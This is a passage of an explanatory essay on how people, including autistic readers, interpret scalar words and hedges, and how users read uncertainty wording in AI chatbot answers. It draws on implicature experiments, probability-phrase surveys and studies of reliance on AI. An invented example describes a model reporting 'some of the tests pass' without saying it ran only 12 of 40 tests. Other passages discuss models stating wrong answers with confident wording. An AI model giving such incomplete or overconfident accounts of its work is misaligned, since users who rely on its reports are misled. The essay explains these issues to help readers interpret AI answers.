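A child who read "some" literally should have totally agreed, but few in any group did. The autistic children differed from typically developing children of their age mainly in rejecting the alien's statement outright rather than considering it partly wrong. Children with IQs similar to those of the autistic children responded in much the same way, so the pattern may not be specific to autism. Every child did the two-option version first, so some may have kept giving all-or-nothing answers. Schaeken and colleagues doubt this because the autistic children did well with the new options on other statements.

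The clearest evidence of difficulty comes from Pastor-Cerezuela, Tordera Yllescas and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehension of Generalized Conversational Implicatures by Children*. They gave Spanish schoolchildren sentences such as "Some guests came to Maria's party" and asked them to choose among three interpretations: everyone Maria invited came, not all the guests she expected came, or exactly three guests came. On five questions about scalar implicatures, 22 autistic children with an average age of nearly eleven got an average of 2.36 right. Non-autistic children of the same age averaged 4.27, and younger non-autistic children with similar vocabularies averaged 3.36. Guessing would average about 1.7. However, Schaeken and colleagues note that only one of the five questions used the word "some".

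*Language in autism* (2023), a review, cites the studies by Schaeken and Pastor-Cerezuela as exceptions to a general finding that autistic people derive scalar implicatures without difficulty. Age may partly explain the different results, since Pijnacker and Chevallier tested adults and adolescents. Pastor-Cerezuela and colleagues suggest that autistic children acquire these inferences more slowly and that most later catch up. But Su and Su (2015) found no difference in Mandarin-speaking children, even in a younger group with an average age of six and a half. That group included only 14 autistic children, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same children as they grow up.

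Language ability is a stronger candidate for explaining who infers "not all" from "some". Among Pijnacker's autistic adults, those with better language skills were more likely to make this inference. *A distinction between linguistic- and social-pragmatics* (Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos, 2020) compared 20 autistic children aged four to ten with three other groups of 20: children with developmental language disorder, non-autistic children of the same age, and younger non-autistic children with similar grammar. A cartoon "Cavegirl" described boxes on a screen, and the children told her whether she was right. Sometimes she used a weak phrase when a stronger one was true, such as "some of the books" when every book was in a box. The autistic children accepted more of these descriptions than non-autistic children of their age, but about as many as the other two groups.

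Vocabulary can't fully explain the results, because the autistic children in Pastor-Cerezuela's study did worse than younger children with similar vocabularies. The number of answer options may explain some of the rest. Pastor-Cerezuela's test and Schaeken's second task had three options, whereas Pijnacker's and Chevallier's tests had two. With two options, someone who thinks a sentence is slightly wrong and someone who thinks it is completely wrong may give the same answer. But the autistic children also did worse than others their age on the Cavegirl task, which had only two options.

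### When the speaker knows only part of the facts

These experiments mostly tested whether people infer "not all" from "some". Few checked whether people stop at step 3 when the speaker isn't well informed, which is closer to what interpreting a hedge requires.

Adults in general do seem to take the speaker's knowledge into account. *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives* describes an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) in which a woman receives three letters. She says she has looked at two or all three of them, depending on the version, and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants divided $100 between bets on how many letters contained checks. According to *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*, people who read that she had looked at all three letters bet much less on three having checks than on two. There was no such difference when she had looked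 at only two.

Hochstein and colleagues tested this in 18 autistic adolescents aged 12 to 18, whose IQs ranged from 71 to 132 and averaged 97. The comparison group was 17 non-autistic adults, mostly of college age.

One task tested whether participants could recognise a speaker's ignorance. Of two toy figures, Farmer Brown could see and Captain Blue wore a blindfold. A toy bear announced that it was taking something and took, for example, a plate but not a cup. The participant then heard that somebody had said, "The bear took a cup or a plate," and had to decide who had said it. The sentence is true, but Farmer Brown would have known which object the bear took, so the speaker was probably Captain Blue. The autistic adolescents were right 83% of the time on sentences like this and did not differ significantly from the adults.

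Another task tested scalar implicature, using a "smart" puppet that always said things just right and a "silly" one that said slightly odd things. Participants saw two toy animals that each had an apple and a strawberry, and decided which puppet had said "Each animal has an apple or a strawberry." Those who inferred "not both" from "or" should have chosen the silly puppet. The autistic adolescents chose it 61% of the time, again without a significant difference from the adults. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference, so these results show that many autistic adolescents can draw both inferences, but not that the groups were equally good at them.

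The most revealing task used three boxes. Farmer Brown opened two of them, and everyone could see that both contained, for instance, strawberries. On some trials he also peeked into the third box without letting the participant see inside, and on others he left it closed. The experimenter asked the participant whether Farmer Brown knew what was in the third box and didn't continue until the participant answered correctly. Farmer Brown then said either "Some of the boxes have strawberries" or "Two of the boxes have strawberries." Finally, the experimenter asked whether the third box had strawberries, and the participant could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

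If Farmer Brown had looked in all three boxes, the expected answer was "no", since he would have said "all" if the third box had strawberries too. The autistic adolescents gave this answer 78% of the time and the adults 75%. If he had looked in only two, the correct answer was "I don't know", which the adults gave 83% of the time but the autistic adolescents only 48%. When the adolescents answered wrongly after hearing "some", they said "no" 79% of the time. They had just said that Farmer Brown didn't know what was in the box, yet they treated his words as evidence about it.

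The autistic adolescents did the opposite of reading literally. They added an inference that the situation didn't justify, going on to step 4 when they should have stopped at step 3. A strictly literal listener would have answered "I don't know" every time, because "some" leaves open whether the third box has strawberries. That listener would have done perfectly when Farmer Brown hadn't seen everything, but badly when he had.

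Hochstein and colleagues conclude that autistic adolescents can reason about what a speaker knows when a task requires it, but may not do so spontaneously. The question about who was speaking required this reasoning, while the question about the box didn't mention the speaker. They also take the results as support for the grammatical theory. If "not all" depended on reasoning about the speaker, people who skipped that reasoning shouldn't have inferred it.

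Another possible explanation from Geurts and colleagues is that the adolescents considered Farmer Brown's knowledge but had trouble suppressing the interpretation "not all", which comes to mind very easily. They compare this to how autistic people sometimes read a word such as "lead" aloud with its more common pronunciation, even when the sentence calls for the other.

The comparison with adults is also a weakness. Non-autistic teenagers might make the same mistake, and the task may have strained the younger group's working memory. Hochstein and colleagues reply that the adolescents did well on control questions that seemed equally demanding. Within the autistic group, IQ predicted performance on the box task, and adding scores from a theory-of-mind test did not improve the prediction. This is some reason to doubt that a specific difficulty in understanding other minds caused the errors.

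### Linguistic and social pragmatics

*The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind* (Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos, 2017) proposes a distinction that could explain these results. *Linguistic pragmatics* covers implied meanings that a person can work out from vocabulary, grammar and the norms of conversation. *Social pragmatics* also requires them to consider what somebody else believes, wants or intends. The Cavegirl task is linguistic because the child and the Cavegirl can both see the boxes. Irony is usually social because the listener has to realise that the speaker doesn't believe what they are saying.

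Their 2020 experiment supports this distinction. Besides the Cavegirl task, the children explained why characters in short stories said things that weren't literally true, such as jokes, white lies and ironic remarks. The autistic children did worse on the stories than both the children with developmental language disorder and the younger children with similar grammar. Across the autistic children and those with developmental language disorder combined, language explained 17% of the variation in Cavegirl scores, and theory of mind made no clear contribution. For the stories, language explained 16% and theory of mind 20%.

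The two tasks differed in other ways, though, since the children had to explain the stories in their own words but only had to tell the Cavegirl whether she was right. The analysis also combined the two groups, so the link with theory of mind may not hold among autistic children alone. Individual results varied a lot, too. Three of the 20 autistic children did better on the stories than the non-autistic children the researchers had paired them with by age.

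*Opening New Worlds of Meaning* (2025), a review of research on figurative language, concludes that many autistic people are relatively strong in linguistic pragmatics and have marked difficulty with social pragmatics. Katsos and Andrés-Roqueta (2021) argue in *Where next for pragmatics and mind reading?* that the situation, not the type of expression, determines which of these a listener needs, so the review's conclusion does not imply that autistic people can always handle "some" and always struggle with irony. Understanding "some" takes only linguistic pragmatics when speaker and listener can see the same things, but it takes social pragmatics when the speaker has seen less.

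Katsos and Andrés-Roqueta describe an experiment that shows how hard it can be for non-autistic people to work out an implied meaning while tracking what the speaker can see. A speaker asks for "the card with pears". The listener can see one card with only pears and another with pears and bananas, but the speaker can't see the first card and so must mean the second. Only 27 of 36 adults and four of 33 six-year-olds consistently chose correctly. All the children had done well when both people could see the relevant cards. Katsos and Andrés-Roqueta predict that combining the two tasks will be especially difficult for some autistic people, but they had not yet tested this.

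They also list cues that lead people to assume they share a view of the situation, such as being in the same place, talking instead of writing, and having understood each other so far. A chatbot conversation lacks the first two, which should prompt users to think about what the model has and hasn't seen. But it may well have the third, and after an hour of useful answers, users might stop asking what an answer is based on.

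In an invented example, a programmer asks an AI model to check a project that has 40 automated tests, and the model reports, "Some of the tests pass." The model may have run all 40, of which three failed, or it may have run only 12, all of which passed.

| What the model did | Reader who automatically infers "not all" | Literal reader | Reader who considers what the model checked |
|---|---|---|---|
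| Ran all 40 tests, of which 37 passed | Correctly concludes that some fail | Doesn't learn that any fail | Correctly concludes that some fail |
| Ran 12 tests, all of which passed | Concludes without evidence that some fail | Leaves open whether all 40 pass | Leaves open whether all 40 pass |

The literal reader is worse off than the automatic reader in the first case and better off in the second. The last column applies only if the programmer knows how many tests the model ran. Without that information, even a reader skilled at inferring implied meaning can't tell the two cases apart.

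"I ran 12 of the 40 tests, and some of the tests pass" would show how much the speaker had checked, as Laura did by saying how many letters she had looked at. Some readers might still infer that not all the tests pass, since the autistic adolescents often inferred "not all" even though they knew Farmer Brown hadn't looked in the third box. A safer report would also state the conclusion: "All 12 tests that I ran passed. I don't know whether the other 28 pass."

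### From "some" to "might"

None of these experiments used "might", so anything they suggest about hedges is an inference. Some research covers other words that express degrees of belief, but it concerns children. In 1998, Ziatas, Durkin and Pratt compared autistic children with other groups on the words "think", "know" and "guess", and looked for links with the children's theory of mind. *Comprehension of the Presupposition Trigger Ye "Also" by Mandarin-Speaking Preschoolers* (An, Bill and Yang, 2020) describes a study of Cantonese-speaking autistic children aged seven to eleven that included "know". Someone who says "She knows that the museum is closed" takes for granted that the museum is closed. The autistic children were worse at recognising such assumptions than non-autistic children of their age, but similar to children with the same language ability. This suggests that language skills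 matter for "know", as they do for "some". But "know" signals that a claim is true, so the study doesn't show whether the children would have noticed doubt.

The task with the blindfolded Captain Blue is the closest evidence on doubt, because people have to infer what the speaker doesn't know from "or", just as they do from "might". The autistic adolescents usually made that inference when the experimenter asked who was speaking. But people rarely ask themselves that about a chatbot's answer. Somebody planning a museum visit asks when last entry is, which is more like asking what is in the box than who is speaking. If autistic readers don't spontaneously consider what a writer knows, they may overlook the doubt in "might" even though they could explain it if asked.

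Geurts and colleagues suggest that the problem is instead in suppressing an inference that comes to mind too easily. If so, "might" should cause less trouble than "some", because the inference that comes to mind, that the writer isn't sure, is correct. Under the grammatical theory, readers could also reach that inference without thinking about the writer, by reading "might" as "possibly but not certainly", just as they can read "some" as "some but not all".

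Researchers could test these explanations against each other by adapting the box task. Farmer Brown would say either "There are strawberries in this box" or "There might be strawberries in this box", and participants would bet on what was inside. If autistic participants bet the same amount after both sentences, they would be overlooking the doubt. If they bet less after "might", as non-autistic people presumably would, their mistakes with "some" would be a poor guide to how they read hedges.

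## How likely readers take a hedged claim to be

A reader who notices that "might" expresses doubt still has to judge how much. Even people who don't read especially literally disagree widely about this, so there is no single normal reading to compare literal readers against. Writers also hedge to be polite, and readers who allow for this sometimes end up further from what the writer meant.

Every reader has a *reader function*, a usually unconscious rule for turning a text into a probability that a claim is true. For example, one reader may give plain claims a 90% chance of being true and "might" claims a 40% chance, while another gives both 90%. How well either function works depends on how often the writer's plain and hedged claims are true.

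### How widely ordinary readers differ

Probably the largest open dataset on how people interpret such phrases comes from an online quiz. Kucharski (2026), in *CAPphrase*, asked over 5,000 people to give a probability from 0% to 100% for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated how much the answers varied.

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 20% | 5% to 30% |
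| "Might happen" | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| "About even" | 50% | 50% to 50% |
| "Realistic possibility" | 60% | 25% to 80% |
| "Likely" | 75% | 60% to 85% |

About one person in ten put "might happen" at 15% or lower, and about one in ten put it at 60% or higher. The answers for "may happen" and "could happen" were almost the same. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people split nearly evenly when they had to say whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. Most readers would therefore miss the difference if a model chose between these phrases to signal different degrees of doubt.

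The respondents were volunteers, most of them highly educated native English speakers, and they saw the phrases without any context. A more varied group might disagree even more. Age and country made little difference, though. For example, Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as those of British respondents.

The quiz left out "possible", one of the hardest words to match to a probability. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In a 1990 review of 20 studies, Mosteller and Youtz found that answers for "possible" clustered near zero and near 50%. Perhaps some people were thinking of things that are only just possible, while others took the word to cover anything that isn't impossible and picked a number in the middle. The second group would be reading literally, because "possible"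 strictly rules out only 0%. A literal reader therefore has to get a number from somewhere other than the word.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), which combines the results of 21 studies, describes earlier findings that each person uses probability words fairly consistently, but that the meanings can differ a lot from one person to the next. People tend to agree on the order of the words but not on the numbers. In one of the studies, "likely" meant anything from 50% to 95%. Most people also don't realise that others read these words differently, so they have little reason to ask what a writer meant.

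This makes it harder to say that literal readers do worse. In the example of the 100 museum claims, half of the 40 "might" claims were true. The reader who ignored the hedge and gave every claim a 74% chance was 24 percentage points too high on those 40. A reader who took "might" to mean 15% would be 35 points too low, which is a larger error.

### Base rates and severity

According to Ulmer and colleagues, people also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event it describes is more common to begin with. For example, "The museum might be closed" suggests a higher probability on Christmas Day than on an ordinary Thursday.

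This makes sense if the reader wants to know whether the museum will be closed, because the hedge and the reader's knowledge of museums are both evidence. But if the writer has already allowed for the date, a reader who also adjusts for it counts the same evidence twice.

Severity has a similar effect. When two events are equally common, people tend to read the same phrase as a higher probability for the worse one. This is harder to justify, because being more serious doesn't make an illness more likely. The best explanation is that people also use hedges to soften bad news.

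### Doubt or politeness?

According to politeness theory, people soften criticism and bad news to protect *face*, meaning their own or the other person's public self-image. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) describes a sample of American English in which speakers used 39% of probability terms to protect face rather than to convey how likely something was.

If people know this, they should suspect politeness more often when the news is worse, and then assume the true probability is higher than the word suggests. Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested this idea with 810 participants in France, who imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, separately, that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common there.

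For each condition, participants rated how well 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% matched what the doctor thought. Bonnefon and Villejoubert took each participant's highest-rated percentage as that person's interpretation. Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word because he wasn't sure or because he wanted to be tactful.

| Average interpretation of "possibly" | People who thought the doctor was unsure | People who thought he was being tactful | Everyone |
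|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% (669 people) | 71% (141 people) | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% (324 people) | 74% (486 people) | 67% |

On average, people thought "possible" deafness was 8 points more probable than "possible" insomnia. But the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times gave almost the same estimates, averaging 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. The difference came mainly from people who thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness but not about insomnia. The share who thought the doctor was being tactful rose from 17% for insomnia to 60% for deafness, and people who thought so gave estimates roughly 16 points higher. An extra 43% of people giving estimates 16 points higher would raise the average by about 7 points, which is close to the whole difference.

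Participants chose whether the hedge showed doubt or tact after giving their ratings, so some may have settled on a high number and then explained it as tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also left out 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness, which made the pattern clearer but the sample less typical. Individual answers varied by far more than 8 points, with a standard deviation of over 30.

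### When missing the tact helps

Suppose a doctor tells two patients that they will "possibly" go deaf, and means a 55% chance. The first patient takes the word as a sign of doubt and correctly estimates about 55%. The second assumes the doctor is being kind and may estimate 74%. But if the doctor actually thinks the chance is 74% and is softening the news, the second patient is right and the first is 19 points too low.

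On these figures, a patient who never assumes the doctor is being tactful will interpret "possibly" more accurately on average than one who always does, if doctors who say it are being tactful less than half the time. Bonnefon and Villejoubert measured what listeners assumed, not how often doctors soften bad news.

Other researchers have studied the people who deliver bad news. In the three experiments in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2013), participants told to be tactful described a risk as lower than those told to be informative. But the instructions may have prompted this, so Sirota and Juanchich let people choose their own approach in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (2015). They asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that a newly bought second-hand car would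 break down and a 50% chance that an investment would lose value. For each risk, participants chose one of seven phrases, ranging from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and then explained their choice.

About 42% of the explanations were that the speaker wanted to be tactful or to be cautious in case they were wrong. The choices for the two stories combined were as follows.

| Speaker's aim | Phrase for less than 50% | Phrase for about 50% | Phrase for more than 50% |
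|---|---|---|---|
| To say what they had in mind (136 messages) | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful (69 messages) | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious in case they were wrong (41 messages) | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Tactful and cautious speakers understated the risk far more often than the others, but most tactful speakers did not understate it. Of all 246 messages, 24% used a phrase that was too low. A friend who revised every phrase upwards to allow for politeness would have moved away from the truth in the other 76%.

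It can still be reasonable to look for tact in general. The true probability in this experiment was always 50%, so every phrase suggesting a low probability was an understatement. In real life, people also use such phrases for risks that are low, and the experiment can't show how often "small probability" is used for a larger one.

When a hedge reports the writer's actual doubt, literal readers may understand it better than readers who consider that it might be politeness. But they still have to notice the doubt. A patient who was told they would possibly go deaf, but ignored "possibly" and expected to go deaf, would misjudge the risk by more than a patient who read the word as either doubt or politeness.

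It isn't known whether autistic readers are less likely to interpret a hedge as tact. It's plausible that some are, because autistic children in Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos's experiment had more trouble than their peers explaining jokes, white lies and irony. But explaining why a character told a white lie is different from deciding whether "possibly" expresses tact or doubt.

Readers can't be sure that a chatbot's hedges follow human habits of politeness. Ulmer and colleagues found that models in role-plays hedged much more in some social settings than in others, which suggests that their hedges partly do. A reader who never takes a chatbot's hedges as tact will interpret them well when they reflect weak evidence, but may underestimate a risk that the model has politely played down.

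### What people do with hedges in AI answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people act on a hedge, which probability judgements don't show. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up online. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Kim and colleagues based these answers on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and picked the questions so that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

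Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. The first group saw the AI's answers with no hedges. For the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges (104 people) | "I'm not sure, but" (92) | "It's not clear, but" (94) | No AI (114) |
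|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less, trust its answers less and get more questions right. All three differences from the group without hedges were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not significant.

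Kim and colleagues directly compared people who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") with people who saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear") and found no significant difference in agreement, confidence or accuracy. The groups clearly differed only in their willingness to use the system, which was lower after first-person hedges (2.91 out of 5, against 3.36).

The two wordings may also have worked in different ways. Kim and colleagues looked separately at the questions that the AI got wrong.

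| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | AI's answer had no hedge | AI's answer had a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 33.0% | – |
| "I'm not sure, but" group | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but" group | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Compared with people who never saw a hedge, people who saw "It's not clear" did better on the hedged answers but were misled just as easily by the unhedged ones. People who saw "I'm not sure" did better on both kinds of answer. One interpretation is that an impersonal hedge makes readers doubt only that answer, while a first-person hedge makes them doubt the whole system. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

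Participants' explanations fit this interpretation. Of those who saw "I'm not sure", 21% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The impersonal wording led more people to blame conflicting information or a hard question. This is close to the literal meaning, since "It's not clear" describes the evidence and "I'm not sure" describes the speaker. A literal-minded reader could take "It's not clear" to mean that nobody knows the answer, and so see no point in looking it up.

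A few participants thought the AI hedged to avoid liability, protect its credibility or seem more human. They resemble a reader who dismisses "You may want to double-check this" as boilerplate. Such readers understand the hedge but don't think they can learn much about the answer from it.

In this experiment, they would have been right, because Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges helped because people were relying too heavily on an AI that was wrong half the time, so any reason to be more careful was useful. The results don't show how much a reader would lose by ignoring hedges that appear more often on wrong answers. Both wordings also state doubt outright, so the experiment gives little evidence about "might", where the reader has to infer the doubt.

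Participants gave the same answer as the AI on more than 70% of the questions where it explicitly expressed doubt. Ordinary readers often don't treat a stated doubt as a reason to change their answer.

Later research is also mixed. In a small experiment on AI answers with citations, hedges made people check the citations more often. Hedges also made people less likely to accept an answer when its citation didn't support it, but had little effect on acceptance when the citation did. This is what a hedge should ideally do. But Terranova and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that suggest people may still overestimate a model's confidence when it hedges.

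### Whether models and people mean the same thing

A model may use a hedge to express a different probability from the one people take it to mean.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability expressions, and compared the answers with the averages from Mosteller and Youtz's review. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed with people about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they tended to give the others higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

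Suppose a model thinks a side effect has a 25% chance and calls it "unlikely". A patient who takes "unlikely" to mean 15% will be more reassured than the model's estimate justifies. If the model said recovery was "unlikely", the same mismatch would make the patient too pessimistic. Petridis and colleagues found some sign that the inflation was greater for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the difference averaged only about two percentage points, and they call it suggestive rather than established.

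Some of the overall inflation may come from the choice of human data. Mosteller and Youtz's figures are over 35 years old, and newer figures for people are closer to the models'. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles average human interpretations of 115 phrases, with about 336 ratings per phrase. In its table, people take "possible" to mean 46% on average, five points below the models' average.

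For "likely" and "unlikely", Kucharski's results are closer to the models' than Mosteller and Youtz's are. The averages for the two words add up to 85% in Mosteller and Youtz's figures, 92% among Kucharski's respondents and about 96% for the models. For "probable" and "improbable", Kucharski's total is 85%, almost the same as the older one and still below the models' 91%. So models and people probably do differ on some words, but the size of the difference depends on which people researchers use for comparison.

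Asking a model what "possible" means also doesn't show when it uses the word. Duan and colleagues had models include uncertainty phrases in their answers to test questions. They converted the phrases into numbers using the human table, then checked whether the answers that would sound surer to people were more often correct. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the surer-sounding answers were correct more often, at least to some extent. The exception was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on school maths problems, where the surer-sounding answers were less likely to be right. An ordinary reader would have done better to ignore the wording of those answers.

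Duan and colleagues then fitted a number to each phrase to best predict whether a model's answers were correct. They report that models often use "possible" for answers that are much less uncertain than people take the word to mean. Petridis and colleagues' result points in the same direction, although the two methods measure different things. The fitted numbers also depend on how hard the questions are, because on an easy test most answers will be right even when the model calls them "possible".

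A model can use probability words consistently and still give readers the wrong idea. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was within 6. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of about 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. Since individual people are fairly consistent too, a model could always use "possible" for 51% while a reader always took it as 37%, which would make the reader's estimate 14 points too low every time.

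A consistent mismatch like this is easier to fix than a random one. Readers who regularly found out which of a model's claims were true could adjust how likely they take its hedged claims to be, even if they had never inferred anything from "possible" before. However, they might have to do this again for another model. When Petridis and colleagues asked models to explain their numbers, each model's answers mostly became more stable, but the differences between models grew.

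A model's interpretation of a hedging phrase can also depend on whether the model treats the accompanying statement as true. Petridis and colleagues describe a study by Belém and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they did. People do this too, but much less. So a model may be a poor substitute for people when developers want to know how readers will interpret a hedge.

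### Differences between languages

A hedge that suits English readers may not work in translation. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, expressing different levels of confidence. Native speakers then gave a lower and an upper bound for how confident the AI seemed that each answer was correct.

Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident wordings higher than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the most confident ones lower. Averaged over all wordings, the Italian ratings ran from 47% to 69%, the English from 39% to 61% and the Japanese from 34% to 60%.

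These differences may arise because Italian speakers read hedges as more confident, or because GPT-5 mini expresses less doubt in Italian than in English. The study can't separate these explanations, because each group rated different sentences. Either way, an Italian answer intended to sound doubtful may sound surer to users than its English equivalent.

Each language had only seven to ten raters in the final data. Three of the ten Hindi speakers were excluded by the attention check, which a reader could fail by taking "might" strictly. The remaining Hindi speakers also gave the least confident wordings relatively high ratings, so the check may have removed attentive people who read the hedges as many Hindi speakers do.

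### No separate results for autistic readers

None of these studies reports its results by autism or autistic traits. Kucharski, for example, asked about age, education, country and experience of English, but nothing that would identify autistic respondents. The figures for "ordinary readers" presumably include some autistic people, but the published results don't separate their answers from everyone else's.

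Adding a short questionnaire on autistic traits to a quiz like Kucharski's would be an easy way to find out. Researchers would need to look at the spread of answers as well as the average. If some autistic readers took "possible" to mean barely possible and others anything up to certain, their average could match everyone else's even though many of them misjudged the same answer in opposite directions.

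## What readers infer from confident wording and from missing hedges

Most claims in AI answers have no hedge. Many readers take an unhedged claim as a sign that the writer knows it's true, and trust it even more if the writer has hedged something else nearby. Literal readers may draw neither inference, but they aren't necessarily less trusting.

### Why a missing hedge suggests knowledge

Readers can take "Last entry is at 4 p.m." as a sign that the writer has good evidence, because a cooperative writer who wasn't sure would have written "might be". That inference depends on the writer noticing their own doubts and reporting them.

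A missing hedge more plausibly signals confidence when the answer hedges something else. A writer who uses no hedges at all may simply never hedge. But a writer who says last entry "might" be at a certain time evidently does report doubts, and could have reported one about Mondays.

Of the 100 museum claims in the example, 74 were true. The model stated 54 of the true claims (73%) and six of the 26 false ones (23%) without a hedge. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees no hedge should therefore raise their confidence in a claim from 74% to 90% (54 out of 60). If the model had hedged at random, a missing hedge would have been no reason to change that confidence.

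The clearest evidence that people read meaning into a missing warning comes from news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines, and the rest saw no warnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered accuracy ratings for those six headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings for the headlines without warnings by 0.011. Both effects are small. Of the participants who were asked about the headlines without warnings, 21.5% said they thought fact-checkers had verified them.

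A second study, with 1,568 social media users, used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on 12 of 16 false headlines. Participants were willing to share 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, while a group that saw no stamps was willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. Participants had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more, since 16 of the 20 were true, but they also trusted the four false ones more. For another group, Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines. A missing stamp then meant only that nobody had checked the headline, so the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

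Hedges in AI answers may not work the same way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw hedges on half of an AI's answers were no more easily misled by the unhedged half.

### What a reader who draws neither inference would believe

A reader who infers nothing from a missing hedge still has to decide whether to believe the claim. The table shows four ways to decide, using invented figures in which 90% of a careful model's unhedged claims are true, compared with 60% of a careless model's.

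| How the reader treats a plain claim | Chance they give it | Error with the careful model | Error with the careless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers that the writer has good evidence | 90% | None | 30 points too high |
| Simply takes it as true | 100% | 10 points too high | 40 points too high |
| Goes by how often chatbots are right overall | 74% | 16 points too low | 14 points too high |
| Waits for the writer to say how sure they are | 50% | 40 points too low | 10 points too low |

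A literal reader could be in any of the last three rows. Someone who takes the claim as true will act much like someone who infers good evidence for it, and both will get to the museum before four, so missing the inference may make little practical difference for plain claims. If the model is careless, the readers in the last two rows do better than the one who draws the usual inference.

We don't know which row is most common among autistic readers. Wilson and Bishop's participants often chose "don't know" rather than infer something the character hadn't said. This may not support the last row, because a plain claim is something the writer did say, so an equally strict reader could accept it.

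An experiment could distinguish between the first two rows by telling some participants that a chatbot never hedges, however weak its evidence. People who infer confidence from plain wording should then trust its plain claims less, while people who simply take claims as true should trust them as much as before. The chatbot would need the same overall accuracy in both conditions, and participants would need to know it.

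### How far people relied on plain answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. Without being asked to, the models used words of certainty or doubt in only 5% of answers. When asked to, six of the nine used significantly more emphatic phrases than hedges. The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, while guessing would have scored 25%.

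Zhou and colleagues showed 25 Americans difficult questions about capital cities, each with the start of a reply from an AI called Marvin. Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with emphatic wording such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it opened with plain wording such as "The answer is". When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

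The participants were a small group answering trivia questions, and they faced no consequences for relying on a wrong answer. They saw no actual answers, so they had little to go on except the wording. The result shows that people treat plain and emphatic wording alike, but not why. Participants may have inferred that Marvin knew the answer, or they may have seen no reason to doubt it.

In another experiment, people played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether Marvin was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin was emphatic only if right and hedged only if wrong, most players learned to use the wording almost perfectly after about 20 rounds. A literal reader could presumably do the same.

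Another group saw five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Their choices were right 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. A group that had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98%. So confident mistakes can do more lasting damage than unnecessary hedges. But each group had only 25 people, and Zhou and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless participants.

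Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they have to guess what confidence means. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users. One took "very confident" to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Others took confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, or how much of it matched its source. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and similar indicators had small effects on how people saw an answer, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct.

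### How training discouraged hedges

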